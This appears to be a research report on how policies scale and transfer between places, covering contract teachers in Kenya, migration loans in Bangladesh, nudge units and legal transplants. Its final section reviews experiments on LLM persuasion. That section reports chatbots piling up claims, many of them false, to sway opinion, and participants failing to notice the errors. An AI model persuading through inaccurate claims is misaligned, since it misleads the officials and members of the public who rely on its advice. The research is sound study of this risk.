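The ministry placed most of the teachers. About seven in eight schools in each group hired someone, and schools in the ministry's group had a teacher for 11.6 of the 17 months, compared with 13.0 in World Vision's group. The ministry's recruits were, if anything, more educated than World Vision's. Class sizes barely fell in either group, because many schools moved an existing teacher elsewhere when the new one arrived.

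The groups differed more clearly in how late teachers were paid. Government teachers waited an average of three months for late salaries, while World Vision's teachers waited two. Each extra month of delay was associated with about 0.06 SD less progress among pupils. If the delays were the cause, this difference would account for a third of the gap. The government group also had higher teacher turnover, and supervisors visited fewer of its schools.

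The other difference was in how teachers understood the contract. In October 2010, four months into the pilot and long before it had results, political pressure led the ministry to hire 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The national teachers' union sued and organised strikes, and in September 2011 the government agreed to make all 18,000 permanent civil servants. The agreement did not cover the teachers in the trial, but 38 per cent of the government group later told researchers that the union had represented their interests, compared with 15 per cent of the World Vision group.

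Bold and colleagues think this weakened the contract. The threat of losing a job makes people work harder only if they believe it, and the example of the 18,000 teachers could lead a teacher hired through the ministry to expect a permanent post however she performed. A World Vision teacher had signed the same terms but had less reason to expect a permanent post. In the government group, pupils gained 0.25 to 0.3 standard deviations less where the teacher had met the union or worked beside one of the 18,000. In the World Vision group, such contact made no difference. Bold and colleagues attribute roughly half of the gap to the political fight.

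That estimate is tentative because it comes from interviews with only 111 teachers and contact with the union was not randomly assigned, so the schools where the union was active may have differed in other ways. A referee suggested that resentment may have motivated the teachers, since low pay may seem more unfair when the same government pays a colleague next door much more. Either way, the growth of the national programme seems to have damaged the pilot only in the schools that the ministry ran.

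The trial also varied the terms of the job. The ministry's best results, a gain of 0.53 SD, came from schools where it hired centrally, paid the higher of two salaries and trained the school's management committee to supervise the teacher. The national programme paid well and hired centrally but dropped the training. In pilot schools with that combination, scores were 0.25 SD lower than in schools with no extra teacher, though chance could explain the difference. Each figure comes from only four schools, so this is weak evidence at most, but it suggests that it is too simple to conclude that the government can't run such a programme.

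The finding of no effect comes from the ministry's 64 pilot schools, and nobody measured what the national reform's 18,000 teachers achieved. The Economist's *More is less* nevertheless describes the finding as showing that the national reform had no effect. An adviser who relied on the article would be citing a real study for something it didn't find.

### Migration loans in Bangladesh

In the Rangpur region of northern Bangladesh, farm work dries up between planting and harvest, and food prices rise. About a third of poor households send someone, nearly always a man, to look for work elsewhere. *Under-investment in a Profitable Technology* (Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak, 2014) reports a 2008 experiment that tested whether the other households sent no one because they couldn't afford to. Households were offered $8.50, about the bus fare, on condition that somebody migrated.

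The trial covered 1,900 households in 100 villages. According to *Conditional Subsidies for Seasonal Labor Migration in Northern Bangladesh* (2017) by GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities to donors, 58 per cent of households with the offer sent a migrant, against 36 per cent of the rest. Total consumption rose by about 7 per cent among all households with the offer, and by around 30 per cent among those that migrated because of the money. Nearly all the benefit therefore went to households that would otherwise have stayed at home, since a 30 per cent gain for the additional 22 per cent of households that migrated averages just under 7 per cent across the whole group.

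A second trial, in 2014, had even better results. In villages where researchers made the offer to about 14 per cent of eligible households, migration among those households rose by 25 percentage points. Where they made the offer to 70 per cent, migration rose by 40 points, perhaps because most migrants travel in groups. A trial in 2013 had failed, which the researchers attributed to political violence and strikes that year, and they did not publish the results.

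Evidence Action, a charity that tries to expand programmes with good trial results, turned the idea into No Lean Season, which gave interest-free loans for the journey. In November 2017, VoxDev's *The path to scale* made the case for expansion. The researchers had already looked for harm to village insurance networks, gender norms and political attitudes and found little. The local partner had worked on the original trial. That same month, GiveWell named No Lean Season one of its top charities and estimated it to be about five times as cost-effective as giving people cash.

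For the 2017 season the programme offered loans to about 158,000 households, and a new trial found that it had not increased migration. Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023), in *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*, later estimated the effect in the original districts at 4 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers repeated the trial in 2018, the loans raised migration by 12 percentage points in the original districts and had no effect in the new ones.

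### Why the loans had less effect

The researchers' preferred explanation starts with the share of eligible households that could get a loan, which Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Lessons learned from a scaleup of a seasonal migration RCT in Bangladesh*. The planners expected 72,000 eligible households in 2017 and set a target of 40,000 loans, enough for 56 per cent of them. That would cover the third who migrate every year plus the 22 per cent whom a loan would persuade. But the staff worked faster than expected and found 150,000 eligible households. Local regulations kept the number of loans at 40,000, now enough for only 27 per cent. This was less than the third who migrate every year, so loan officers could meet the whole target with men who would have left anyway.

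This could happen without anyone behaving badly, because regular migrants already have plans and ask for loans first, and an officer with a quota has no reason to turn them away. People who had migrated before were over-represented among the borrowers in 2017, which had not happened in earlier trials. GiveWell also found that staff went back to only 20 per cent of the households that had first said no. Of those revisited, 60 per cent accepted, but most second offers came in November and December, when the lean season was ending or over.

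In 2018 the managers dropped the explicit targets and told officers to look for people who would not otherwise migrate. The number of loans more than doubled, to nearly 90,000, but only about half of eligible households remembered getting an offer, and those with a history of migration were more likely to remember one. Mitchell and colleagues estimate from these answers that officers put about half as much effort into households that a loan would have persuaded to migrate as into regular migrants who wanted one. The estimate comes from a preliminary draft and relies on memory. Households that took a loan and migrated will probably remember the offer better than those that ignored it, even if officers tried equally hard with both.

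The researchers could test several rival explanations.

Severe floods delayed the programme in 2017. But villages with above-average rain responded only about 3 points less to the loans, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

So many people might have migrated that there weren't enough jobs for them. To check, the researchers left one village without loans in the middle of each group of villages that had them. If jobs were running out, fewer people should have left the villages without loans, but slightly more did.

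The loans may have had less effect in 2018 because households were richer and fewer needed help. People in the area ate nearly 25 per cent more calories than in 2008. Mitchell and colleagues tested this explanation with the same kind of reweighting as the transport formula, applying the 2008 effects to the mix of households in 2018. This predicted an effect of 21.9 points, almost the same as the original, but the loans achieved only 12. The drop was therefore probably due to something other than the household characteristics in the data.

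The new districts bordered the old ones, and households in both had similar incomes, education and histories of migration. An official could not have predicted from the data that the loans would have no effect in the new districts. Households there were about as likely as those in the old districts to remember an offer, so poor outreach does not obviously explain the difference.

A badly set target seems a good explanation for the failure in 2017, since the numbers alone could have produced it. It may also partly explain the 2018 results in the original districts, but the results in the new districts remain unexplained.

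In 2018 about 41 per cent of eligible households migrated with a loan, the same share as in 2008. An official who monitored only the programme's own records of loans and journeys would have concluded that it was working as well as ever. Finding out how many of those journeys would have happened anyway required a comparison with villages that had no loans.

### How No Lean Season closed

After the 2017 result, GiveWell and Evidence Action agreed to remove No Lean Season from GiveWell's top charities. GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season’s top charity status* reports that GiveWell had lowered its estimate of the programme's effect from 80 to 40 per cent of the best effect in the 2014 trial. Evidence Action stopped raising money for the programme and planned to decide its future after the 2018 trial.

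Evidence Action closed the programme before the results arrived. *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* recounts that in February 2019 the charity learned of allegations that its local partner had tried to bribe the government agency that approved the programme. Outside investigators could not corroborate any bribe, but the charity says the partner's limited cooperation and its staff's contradictory reports made it hard to establish what had happened. Evidence Action ended the partnership. It estimated that finding another partner and rebuilding might take one or two years, and decided that its money would do more good elsewhere.

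So, as Evidence Action also points out, the closure doesn't show that migration subsidies fail. The 2008 and 2014 trials measured the effects of subsidies delivered by a competent partner, but they didn't test whether the programme could survive losing that partner.

A large programme can also reveal rare harms. In January 2019 a truck fell onto a shelter where migrant brickworkers were sleeping and killed 13 people. Five of the dead came from households in the programme, and four of those were boys aged 15 to 17, although the rules required migrants to be adults. Evidence Action says the accident did not drive its decision, and that its trials show no sign that the loans increased underage migration. But a trial with 1,900 households is too small to provide much evidence about risks this rare.

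A newer trial suggests another way that subsidising migration could fail in a new place. *Remittance Frictions and Seasonal Poverty* (Mobarak, Vernot and Kharel, 2026) studied two districts in western Nepal where 79 per cent of households already send a migrant to Indian or Nepali cities. Families still went hungry in the lean season, because most migrants brought their earnings home by hand at harvest time, when food was relatively plentiful. The researchers lent randomly chosen households about $90 to tide them over. The families ate better and spent more on fertiliser, their rice harvest grew, and 98 per cent repaid the loan when the migrant came home. The trial tested the loan, not faster ways of sending money, so the evidence that slow remittances were the problem is indirect. But a bus fare would probably have achieved little in those districts, since most households already had a migrant.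 They lacked a way to get the money home in time, a support factor that the slogan "subsidise migration" leaves out.

### Nudges in journals and in government offices

The first migration result is unlikely to have been luck, because the 2014 trial repeated it. In nudge research, the main problem seems to be inflated first results. A nudge is a small change in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, that leaves people's options and financial incentives largely unchanged. Governments have set up more than 200 "nudge units" to design and test nudges.

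DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the records of every trial that two of the largest American nudge units had run. They analysed 126 of these trials, with 23 million participants, and compared them with nudge trials in academic journals, drawn from two earlier reviews. The average nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the government units' trials.

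*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020), an earlier draft, reports that the journal group consisted of 26 trials with 74 nudges and about 505,000 participants. A typical nudge in that group was tested on 484 people, compared with about 10,000 for a typical nudge in the government units.

Published results from small trials overstate effects when only the successful trials are published. A trial with 484 people per group has a good chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least 6.3 points, and its estimate must be at least roughly 4.4 points to reach statistical significance. If the true effect is 1.4 points, the trial will reach significance only when chance more than triples the estimate. The journal sample is consistent with those trials being published and the others going unpublished. Over four times as many papers had a best result just above the usual significance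 threshold as just below it, and there was no such jump in the units' records.

The published paper attributes about 70 per cent of the gap between the journals and the units, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points, to this selective publication, made worse by small samples. The 2020 draft had suggested that it could explain the whole gap. Most of the remaining 30 per cent comes from differences in the nudges. Academics more often approached people in person, while the units mostly sent letters and emails.

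The units were not repeating the academics' experiments, so the comparison can't show that any particular nudge lost its effect. An effect of 1.4 points isn't a failure, since adding a sentence to a letter that a city is already sending costs almost nothing, but expecting 8.7 points is harmful. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to guess the units' average effect, the median answer was 4 points, although people who worked on nudges professionally guessed 1.95. Those practitioners had presumably seen unpublished trials. A consultant or language model that relies only on the published literature is likely to overestimate effects, even if every citation is accurate.

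### How far results vary

Contract teachers, migration loans and nudges are well-known cases, and people may remember them because they were disappointing. For a broader check, Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, collected results from evaluations of development programmes, including bed nets, deworming, school meals and contract teachers. She measured how well one study predicts another of the same kind of programme. Her collection had 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 types of programme, according to Wiblin and Harris (2018) in *Eva Vivalt’s research suggests social science findings don’t generalize*.

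A typical result differed by almost 100 per cent from the average of similar studies. If earlier trials of a programme averaged a gain of 0.2 SD, a difference of that size would put the next result near zero or near 0.4. *Generalisability*, a chapter from an online guide to trial design, reports two more of her figures. For the median programme and outcome, predictions from other studies got the direction of the effect right only 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. By another measure of error, which gives extra weight to large misses, predictions were off by about 249 per cent of the average effect.

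Part of this variation is noise, since two small trials in the same town would also give different results. In a World Bank post on an earlier version of the data, Vivalt noted that the margin of error around a given result overlapped with those of about three-quarters of the other results for the same programme and outcome. The remaining quarter clearly differed. An official who has only one trial has to allow for both noise and real differences, because she can't tell which produced its result.

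Government-run programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after Vivalt adjusted for study size. This matches the Kenyan trial, but implementers in Vivalt's comparison were not randomly assigned, and governments may take on harder problems or poorer areas.

Location explained surprisingly little of the difference in results. In an online discussion titled *Do Prof Eva Vivalt’s results show ‘evidence-based’ development isn’t all it’s cut out to be?*, a commenter who appears to be Vivalt wrote that a result from Kenya does not predict other results from Kenya very well, and that details of implementation matter. Officials often ask whether anyone has tried a policy in their own country, but this evidence suggests they should also ask who ran it and how. The Kenyan government's own pilot of contract teachers seems to have failed, even though a trial in Kenya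 had succeeded.

### A programme that changed before it grew

Governments can expand some programmes successfully, such as the mass deworming campaigns that Bold and colleagues cite. A deworming pill probably requires less of an organisation than a contract does, because the pill works regardless of what the person handing it out believes about her career.

Teaching is harder to move, but one example from India is encouraging. It grew out of the urban tutoring trial that had helped make the case for contract teachers. That trial can be described as a charity hiring cheap extra staff, or as a charity teaching children what they were ready to learn instead of what the syllabus prescribed for their grade. Pratham, the charity, built on the second description. Its method, now called Teaching at the Right Level, tests children in basic reading and arithmetic, groups them by what they can do, and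 teaches each group at that level.

Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues (2016), in *Mainstreaming an Effective Intervention*, describe Pratham's attempt to bring the method into government schools. In the states of Bihar and Uttarakhand, Pratham trained and supported the regular teachers, who liked the training but did not adopt the method in their ordinary lessons. Government teachers did use it in summer camps in Bihar, and their pupils improved. This suggests that the teachers were able to use the method, and that the obstacle was the regular school day, when their job was to finish the textbook.

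Pratham and the researchers then tested two new versions of the programme. In Haryana, schools set aside an hour a day for the method and regrouped pupils by level for that hour. Government supervisors trained by Pratham visited to help. Language scores rose by 0.15 SD. In Uttar Pradesh, Pratham's own team ran intensive "learning camps" in schools for a total of 40 days, with extra camps in the summer. Language scores there rose by 0.70 SD.

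The Haryana version kept the government's teachers and removed the obstacle that had stopped them. The Uttar Pradesh version mostly avoided that obstacle by bringing in Pratham's people. The gap between 0.15 and 0.70 doesn't measure the effect of the implementer, because the two states and programmes differ in too many other ways, but it is in the same direction as the Kenyan trial's result. A government also faces an awkward choice between the two versions, because the one with the larger effect depends on an outside organisation having enough people to send.

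Both versions came out of a failed trial in which researchers had measured test scores and also observed whether teachers used the method. The summer camps showed that the same teachers could succeed under different conditions. If the researchers had found only "no effect" in Bihar, Pratham would have had no reason to ask for a separate hour.

Kenya also tried a version, which Evidence Action describes in *Exited Programs*. From 2014, the organisation worked with the Kenyan government to send more than 2,000 young volunteers into primary schools, where they taught reading to over 50,000 struggling pupils. The volunteers reported that 65 per cent of their pupils moved up at least one reading level, but there was no comparison group to show how many would have done so anyway. The programme had strong political and financial support until 2018 but stopped in 2019 because it lacked resources.

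## The record of laws and institutions copied between countries

Researchers could assign contract teachers to Kenyan schools by lottery, but they can rarely assign constitutions, court systems or anti-corruption agencies to countries that way. The evidence on whether laws and institutions still work when copied to another country therefore comes mostly from case histories and comparisons of countries that copied them. Such cases are common because most countries took their basic legal system from elsewhere, usually from Europe in the nineteenth or early twentieth century.

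### Legal transplants in 49 countries

A legal transplant is a law or legal system that one country receives from another, by choice or under foreign rule. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2001; published in the *European Economic Review* in 2003), Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard asked whether the law a country received matters more than how the country received it. Earlier research on the same 49 non-socialist countries had found that English-style law gave investors the best protection on paper, and some readers concluded that poor countries should adopt it.

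Berkowitz and his co-authors called ten countries "origins" because they had developed their legal systems largely at home: Britain, France, Germany, Austria, Switzerland, the United States and four Nordic countries. The other 39 were transplants. A transplant counted as receptive if it passed either of two tests:

- **Adaptation.** Its lawmakers changed the foreign law to suit local conditions, or at least made an informed choice between alternatives.
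- **Familiarity.** Its people already knew the law's basic principles, through a shared legal history or because settlers had brought the law with them.

Eleven of the 39 countries were classed as receptive to the laws they copied. Australia, Belgium, Canada, Ireland and New Zealand qualified because they were already familiar with the laws; Argentina, Chile, Israel and Japan because they adapted them; and Italy and the Netherlands for both reasons. The other 28, including Brazil, India, Nigeria and Spain, were classed as unreceptive. Colombia is an extreme case. Its lawmakers copied Spain's commercial code of 1829 almost blindly, but dropped the requirement that companies get state approval, which was then common in Europe. They restored it at the end of the century, when most other countries had relaxed it. The legislative records contain no reason for either change.

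To measure how well each country's legal institutions worked, the researchers combined five survey ratings from 1980 to 1995, each on a scale from zero to ten:

Legality = 0.381 × efficiency of the judiciary + 0.578 × rule of law + 0.503 × absence of corruption + 0.347 × safety from expropriation + 0.384 × safety from broken government contracts

A statistical procedure chose the weights to capture as much as possible of the variation between countries. Scores ran from 8.5 to 21.9, with an average of 16. The researchers then estimated how the score varied with a country's history:

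Legality = 16.7 − 3.0 (if unreceptive) − 2.1 (if its law is French in origin) + 4.3 (if it belongs to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries)

An unreceptive transplant scored 3 points, or 0.7 standard deviations, lower than an otherwise similar country. Receptive transplants did about as well as origins. The gap remained when the researchers reclassified doubtful countries, and it grew slightly, to 0.87 standard deviations, when they used a different set of ratings from 1997–98.

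Berkowitz and colleagues also found that each extra point of legality was associated with about 39 per cent more income per person. On that basis, they estimated that a receptive transplant would have raised Colombia's 1994 income per person from $1,400 to about $3,785.

### What a comparison of countries cannot show

The Colombian estimate assumes that better legal institutions make countries richer, but rich countries can also afford better courts. Investors may also rate a country's courts highly because the country is rich. Legality and income are so closely correlated in this sample (0.91) that the two are hard to separate.

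Receptive and unreceptive countries also differed in many ways besides their law. Seven of the eleven receptive transplants were in western Europe or were British colonies with heavy European settlement. The poorest countries in the sample, such as Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan, were all unreceptive, and they could have had weak courts for many other reasons. Controlling for OECD membership helps only a little, because it leaves few similar countries to compare. Only four of the 28 unreceptive countries were members, and only three of the other 21 were not.

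The researchers had to use judgement to decide which countries were receptive, and they already knew which countries had prospered. For example, they put Hong Kong in the unreceptive group, even though an 1844 ordinance applied English law there except where local circumstances made it inappropriate, which sounds like adaptation.

For a lawmaker, the most useful finding would be that adapting a foreign law makes it work better, since she can't change her country's legal history. But only six countries passed the adaptation test, and two of those were already familiar with the law. Berkowitz and colleagues are rightly cautious, and advise borrowing from a country with a similar legal heritage or first spending heavily on legal information and training. Their data are also about whole legal systems adopted long ago, so they can't show how a single new statute would fare.

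### Isomorphic mimicry

In early twentieth-century China, many firms called themselves limited liability companies but remained unincorporated family businesses. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes the same pattern in governments and calls it isomorphic mimicry, in which an organisation adopts the outward form of a successful one without its function. The term comes from biology, where a harmless snake can gain protection by having the same coloured bands as a venomous one.

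On their account, mimicry lasts because it brings public agencies legitimacy, which they need to attract money and staff. An agency can earn legitimacy by producing results or by resembling agencies elsewhere that do. If foreign donors reward new laws, training sessions and organisation charts, resemblance is easier. The agency is then given tasks that are too hard for it, a problem termed "premature load bearing", and it fails at them.

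A well-documented case is Mozambique's system for managing public money. After its civil war, the country rewrote its finance laws and installed a modern information system, and money began to move through the government more efficiently. Mozambique scored higher than every African country except South Africa and Mauritius on a framework that donors use to assess public finances. However, it averaged a B on the indicators that cover laws and formal procedures and a C on those that cover what officials actually do. The budget documents were exemplary, but it was hard to find out what happened to the money afterwards. Internal controls and audits were deficient, and the offices that delivered services reported little or nothing. Ministry officials said that the new system needed management skills they didn't have, and that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

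This is good evidence that Mozambique's laws improved more than its practice, though its practice did improve somewhat. A gap of one grade could also appear halfway through a sincere reform, since a parliament can pass a law much faster than thousands of officials can change how they work. A single assessment can't show whether the gap was closing.

*Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) reports that Uganda's anti-corruption laws scored 99 out of 100, but the country had the largest rated gap between law and practice. In the Solomon Islands, the showcase products of a foreign mission to restore security and justice were a courthouse and a jail that each cost millions of dollars. The courthouse was used twice in its first year. Magistrates seldom visited, and the backlog of 800 cases was growing.

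Pritchett and colleagues also calculate that the 15 weakest countries, improving at their average pace since independence, would take 672 years to match Singapore. This assumes a constant rate of progress, and the figure would be the same if war or poverty, rather than mimicry, were the cause.

They accept some copying. A good vaccine works nearly everywhere, and there are only a few ways to stop hyperinflation. But they expect trouble when a policy depends on many staff using their own judgement face to face with the public, as teachers, police officers and judges do. The Kenyan ministry's trouble with contract teachers fits this pattern.

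### What copies leave out

The political scientists David Dolowitz and David Marsh, in *Learning from Abroad* (2000), give three reasons why a policy may fail after a government borrows it:

- **Uninformed transfer.** The borrower knows too little about the policy and how it operates in its original country.
- **Incomplete transfer.** The borrower leaves out elements that were crucial to the policy's success there.
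- **Inappropriate transfer.** The borrower pays too little attention to economic, social, political and ideological differences between the two countries.

Colombia's commercial code looks like an uninformed transfer, the Solomon Islands courthouse like an incomplete one, and Mozambique's finance system like an inappropriate one. The categories overlap, though. Mozambique's transfer was arguably all three, because if the reformers had asked the ministries what they needed, they might have noticed that the necessary management skills were missing. The list is most useful as a set of questions to ask about a transfer. An incomplete transfer is close to what Cartwright would call a missing support factor.

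Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) offers one reason why planners overlook local practices. To tax or plan for a large population, a government has to make it "legible" by reducing it to maps, registers and standard measures. Practices that don't fit the categories drop out of the record, so a planner who works from the record will leave them out.

Scott's opening example is scientific forestry in Germany, which began in the eighteenth century. State foresters were interested in timber, so they measured it. They replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, which were easier to count and cut. The first planting grew well, but later ones did worse, partly because the foresters had removed the undergrowth and mix of species that kept the soil fertile. Villagers also lost the food, medicines and other goods they had taken from the old forest, none of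 which appeared in the accounts.

Scott uses the Greek word *metis* for the practical knowledge people gain from experience in a particular place, such as a farmer's sense of when to plant. This knowledge is hard to write down, and he thinks formal plans depend on it more than planners realise.

He does not claim that every plan based on records will fail. The great disasters he describes needed a legible society, planners with too much faith in scientific design, an authoritarian state willing to impose the design, and a public too weak to resist. Where people can object, they can tell planners what the record omits. Pritchett and colleagues are sympathetic to small projects that draw on local knowledge, but point out that few have grown enough to change a whole system.

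### Copies that took root

Copying has also worked. Krause (2013), replying to Pritchett and his co-authors in *Of institutions and butterflies*, says it worked very well in Japan, which in the late nineteenth century copied its postal system from Britain, its police from France and its army from Prussia.

Japan took more care over its legal codes, as Berkowitz and colleagues would recommend. Courts introduced elements of Western law gradually from the 1870s. Early drafts of the civil and commercial codes followed French law, but the drafters then turned mainly to German law and left room for local custom. John Henry Wigmore, an American legal scholar who observed the reforms, concluded that the codes did not conflict with existing custom.

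Singapore fits their finding less well. Britain brought English law there in the nineteenth century and applied it to the local population in criminal and commercial matters. They class Singapore as unreceptive, so their equation predicts a legality score of 13.7, well below average. Yet Singapore is at the top of the scale that Pritchett and colleagues use to compare government effectiveness in 2008. This shows that a country can build strong institutions on unfamiliar law that a colonial power imposed, though one exception doesn't refute an average. Singapore's own governments may deserve more credit than English law.

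Krause argues that mimicry is harmless, or even useful, when a government can adapt what it copies. In the 1990s, Swedish officials reformed their budget process partly because an index of budget institutions placed Sweden in the "spaghetti league" with Italy. Even copying a law without intending to enforce it can be rational for a government, if passing the law brings cheaper loans.

He is concerned about what he calls institutional ventriloquism, in which foreign advisers plan and carry out reforms for a government too fragmented to act as a single body. In a study of eight countries recovering from conflict, seven tried to introduce multi-year budget plans, often before they could keep to a one-year budget. Only one of the seven attempts could count as a success.

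A government's reasons for copying also matter, and the word "mimicry" does not distinguish between them. In *Varieties of state-building in Africa*, Yanguas (2017) found that Uganda introduced highly visible reforms to secure donor money, as long as they did not threaten the ruling coalition. Rwanda's government protected its reforms because it wanted them to strengthen its legitimacy at home.

### Signs to look for before adoption

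These theories are better at explaining failures than at predicting them. Krause says nobody knows enough about what separates successful copiers from the rest. The problem is clearest with incomplete transfer, because people often learn which elements were crucial only when a copy fails without them. If Japan's reforms had failed, a critic could easily have blamed the government for copying its post office, police and army from three different countries. Similarly, a new anti-corruption agency that has not yet convicted anyone could be a case of mimicry or could just need more time.

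Still, each theory suggests things that an official can check in advance.

| Theory | What to find out before adopting the law or institution |
|---|---|
| Legal transplants | Did lawmakers compare several models and adjust the one they chose? Do local judges and lawyers already understand its principles? |
| Isomorphic mimicry | Will funders reward the new law itself, or its results? Can the agency already do a simpler version of the job? |
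| Dolowitz and Marsh | Has anyone studied how the policy runs from day to day in its original country, what it depends on there, and how the two countries differ? |
| Scott | Which people and activities do the official records leave out? Can those people object, and would the plan change if they did? |

None of these studies rated proposed reforms on such signs in advance and then checked which succeeded. Berkowitz and colleagues came closest, since an observer at the time could have seen whether lawmakers did their research and whether people knew the law. But Singapore would have failed that test, so failing it is a better reason to investigate further, or to start with something reversible, than to reject a reform outright.

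## Experiments on AI advice: how convincing it is and whether it works

A lawmaker who wants to copy a foreign law can look at how it has worked abroad. An official who asks an LLM for a proposal may get one that nobody has tried, which leaves her little to judge it by except the text. Many experiments have tested whether people find such text convincing, but far fewer have tested what happens when someone acts on it.

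### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, recruited through a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with one of 19 LLMs, which had instructions to win them over to a particular position. The experiments covered 707 issues in areas such as health care, tax and immigration. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, averaged across the versions of the experiment, moved opinion by 9.4 points.

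Bigger models were only slightly more persuasive. The researchers estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because of post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from its main body of text.

The researchers also did their own post-training. They trained a second model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for the freely available models they tried and raised one small model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models the gain was only 0.6 points. At best, post-training made a model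 51 per cent more persuasive. Telling the model about the person it was talking to, such as her age, party and reasons for her view, added less than half a point.

The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers compared eight sets of instructions, including ones to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values and simply to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions to supply plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, 27 per cent more than the 8.3 points for the plain instruction to persuade. Moral appeals did worse than the plain instruction.

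A 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinion by about 7 points, while a conversation with the same model moved it by about 10. Policy recommendations usually come as documents, but officials would probably be easier to sway if they talked through their options with a chatbot than if they only read its memo.

### More claims, and more false ones

To find out why facts and evidence worked so well, Hackenburg and colleagues used LLMs to count and check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, and compared a sample of the results with professional fact-checkers' judgements. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across all versions of the experiment, and for 75 per cent among models post-trained by their own developers.

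Overall, 81 per cent of the claims counted as accurate, meaning the checker scored them above 50 out of 100. But accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. The table shows both changes in percentage points.

| Change to the model | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Sending the reply with the highest predicted effect (freely available models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
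| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (freely available models) | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |

The instruction to use facts caused one of the largest drops in accuracy. With it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62 per cent were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78 per cent were accurate. Conversations under the instruction to use facts therefore contained about twice as many true claims as the others, and more than four times as many false ones.

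The false claims do not seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but it did not become more persuasive. Among conversations with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. Perhaps the false claims appeared because a model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes runs out of ones it has good grounds for.

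Telling a model to cite facts does not always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the same instruction on newer models. Their experiments, with 19,145 Americans, covered college fees for illegal immigrants and the minimum wage. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT much less so. The models were still more effective than ordinary campaigning. On college fees, they raised support by about 20 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for a short video of a human advocate. The GPT result doesn't settle whether models persuade people by making more claims.

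### Chatbots against champion debaters

Human advisers can also pile up facts, but LLMs were more persuasive than skilled debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The study compared LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with several groups of human persuaders. The strongest group was 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten British policy positions that everyone had to argue for. They had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

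The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the AI, see its instructions, and look up what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, though the increase could be due to chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' reply length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The number of factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

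The number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness across the human and AI groups, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Participants were bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

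Unlike ordinary policy advisers, the debaters had to type every word during the conversation, because the researchers had disabled pasting. A consultant can spend months writing a 90-page report, so an AI's lead over human experts may be smaller for written reports. But whether a person or an AI wrote the report, a large number of claims makes it persuasive, and the overseer can't easily tell how many of them are false.

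The effects also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. This fading offers little protection to a ministry that signs a contract within weeks of reading the advice.

### Members of the public and officials

The participants in these experiments were members of the public, not officials. They were paid to take part online and had no responsibility for the policies. They rated how far they agreed with an opinion, rather than deciding whether a particular institution should adopt a particular plan. Nobody checked whether the policies would have worked.

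In the debating experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew a fair amount about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. An official will often know more about the subject than the participants did, so the AI's advantage may be slightly smaller with officials.

It is also unclear how often people act on advice that convinces them. In the last of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. An AI instructed to raise money got about 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a donation with an AI adviser or another person, or did not discuss it at all. They judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than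 the human ones, but donations were about the same in all three groups. The results of the two studies may differ because the first AI's task was to raise money and the second's was to advise.

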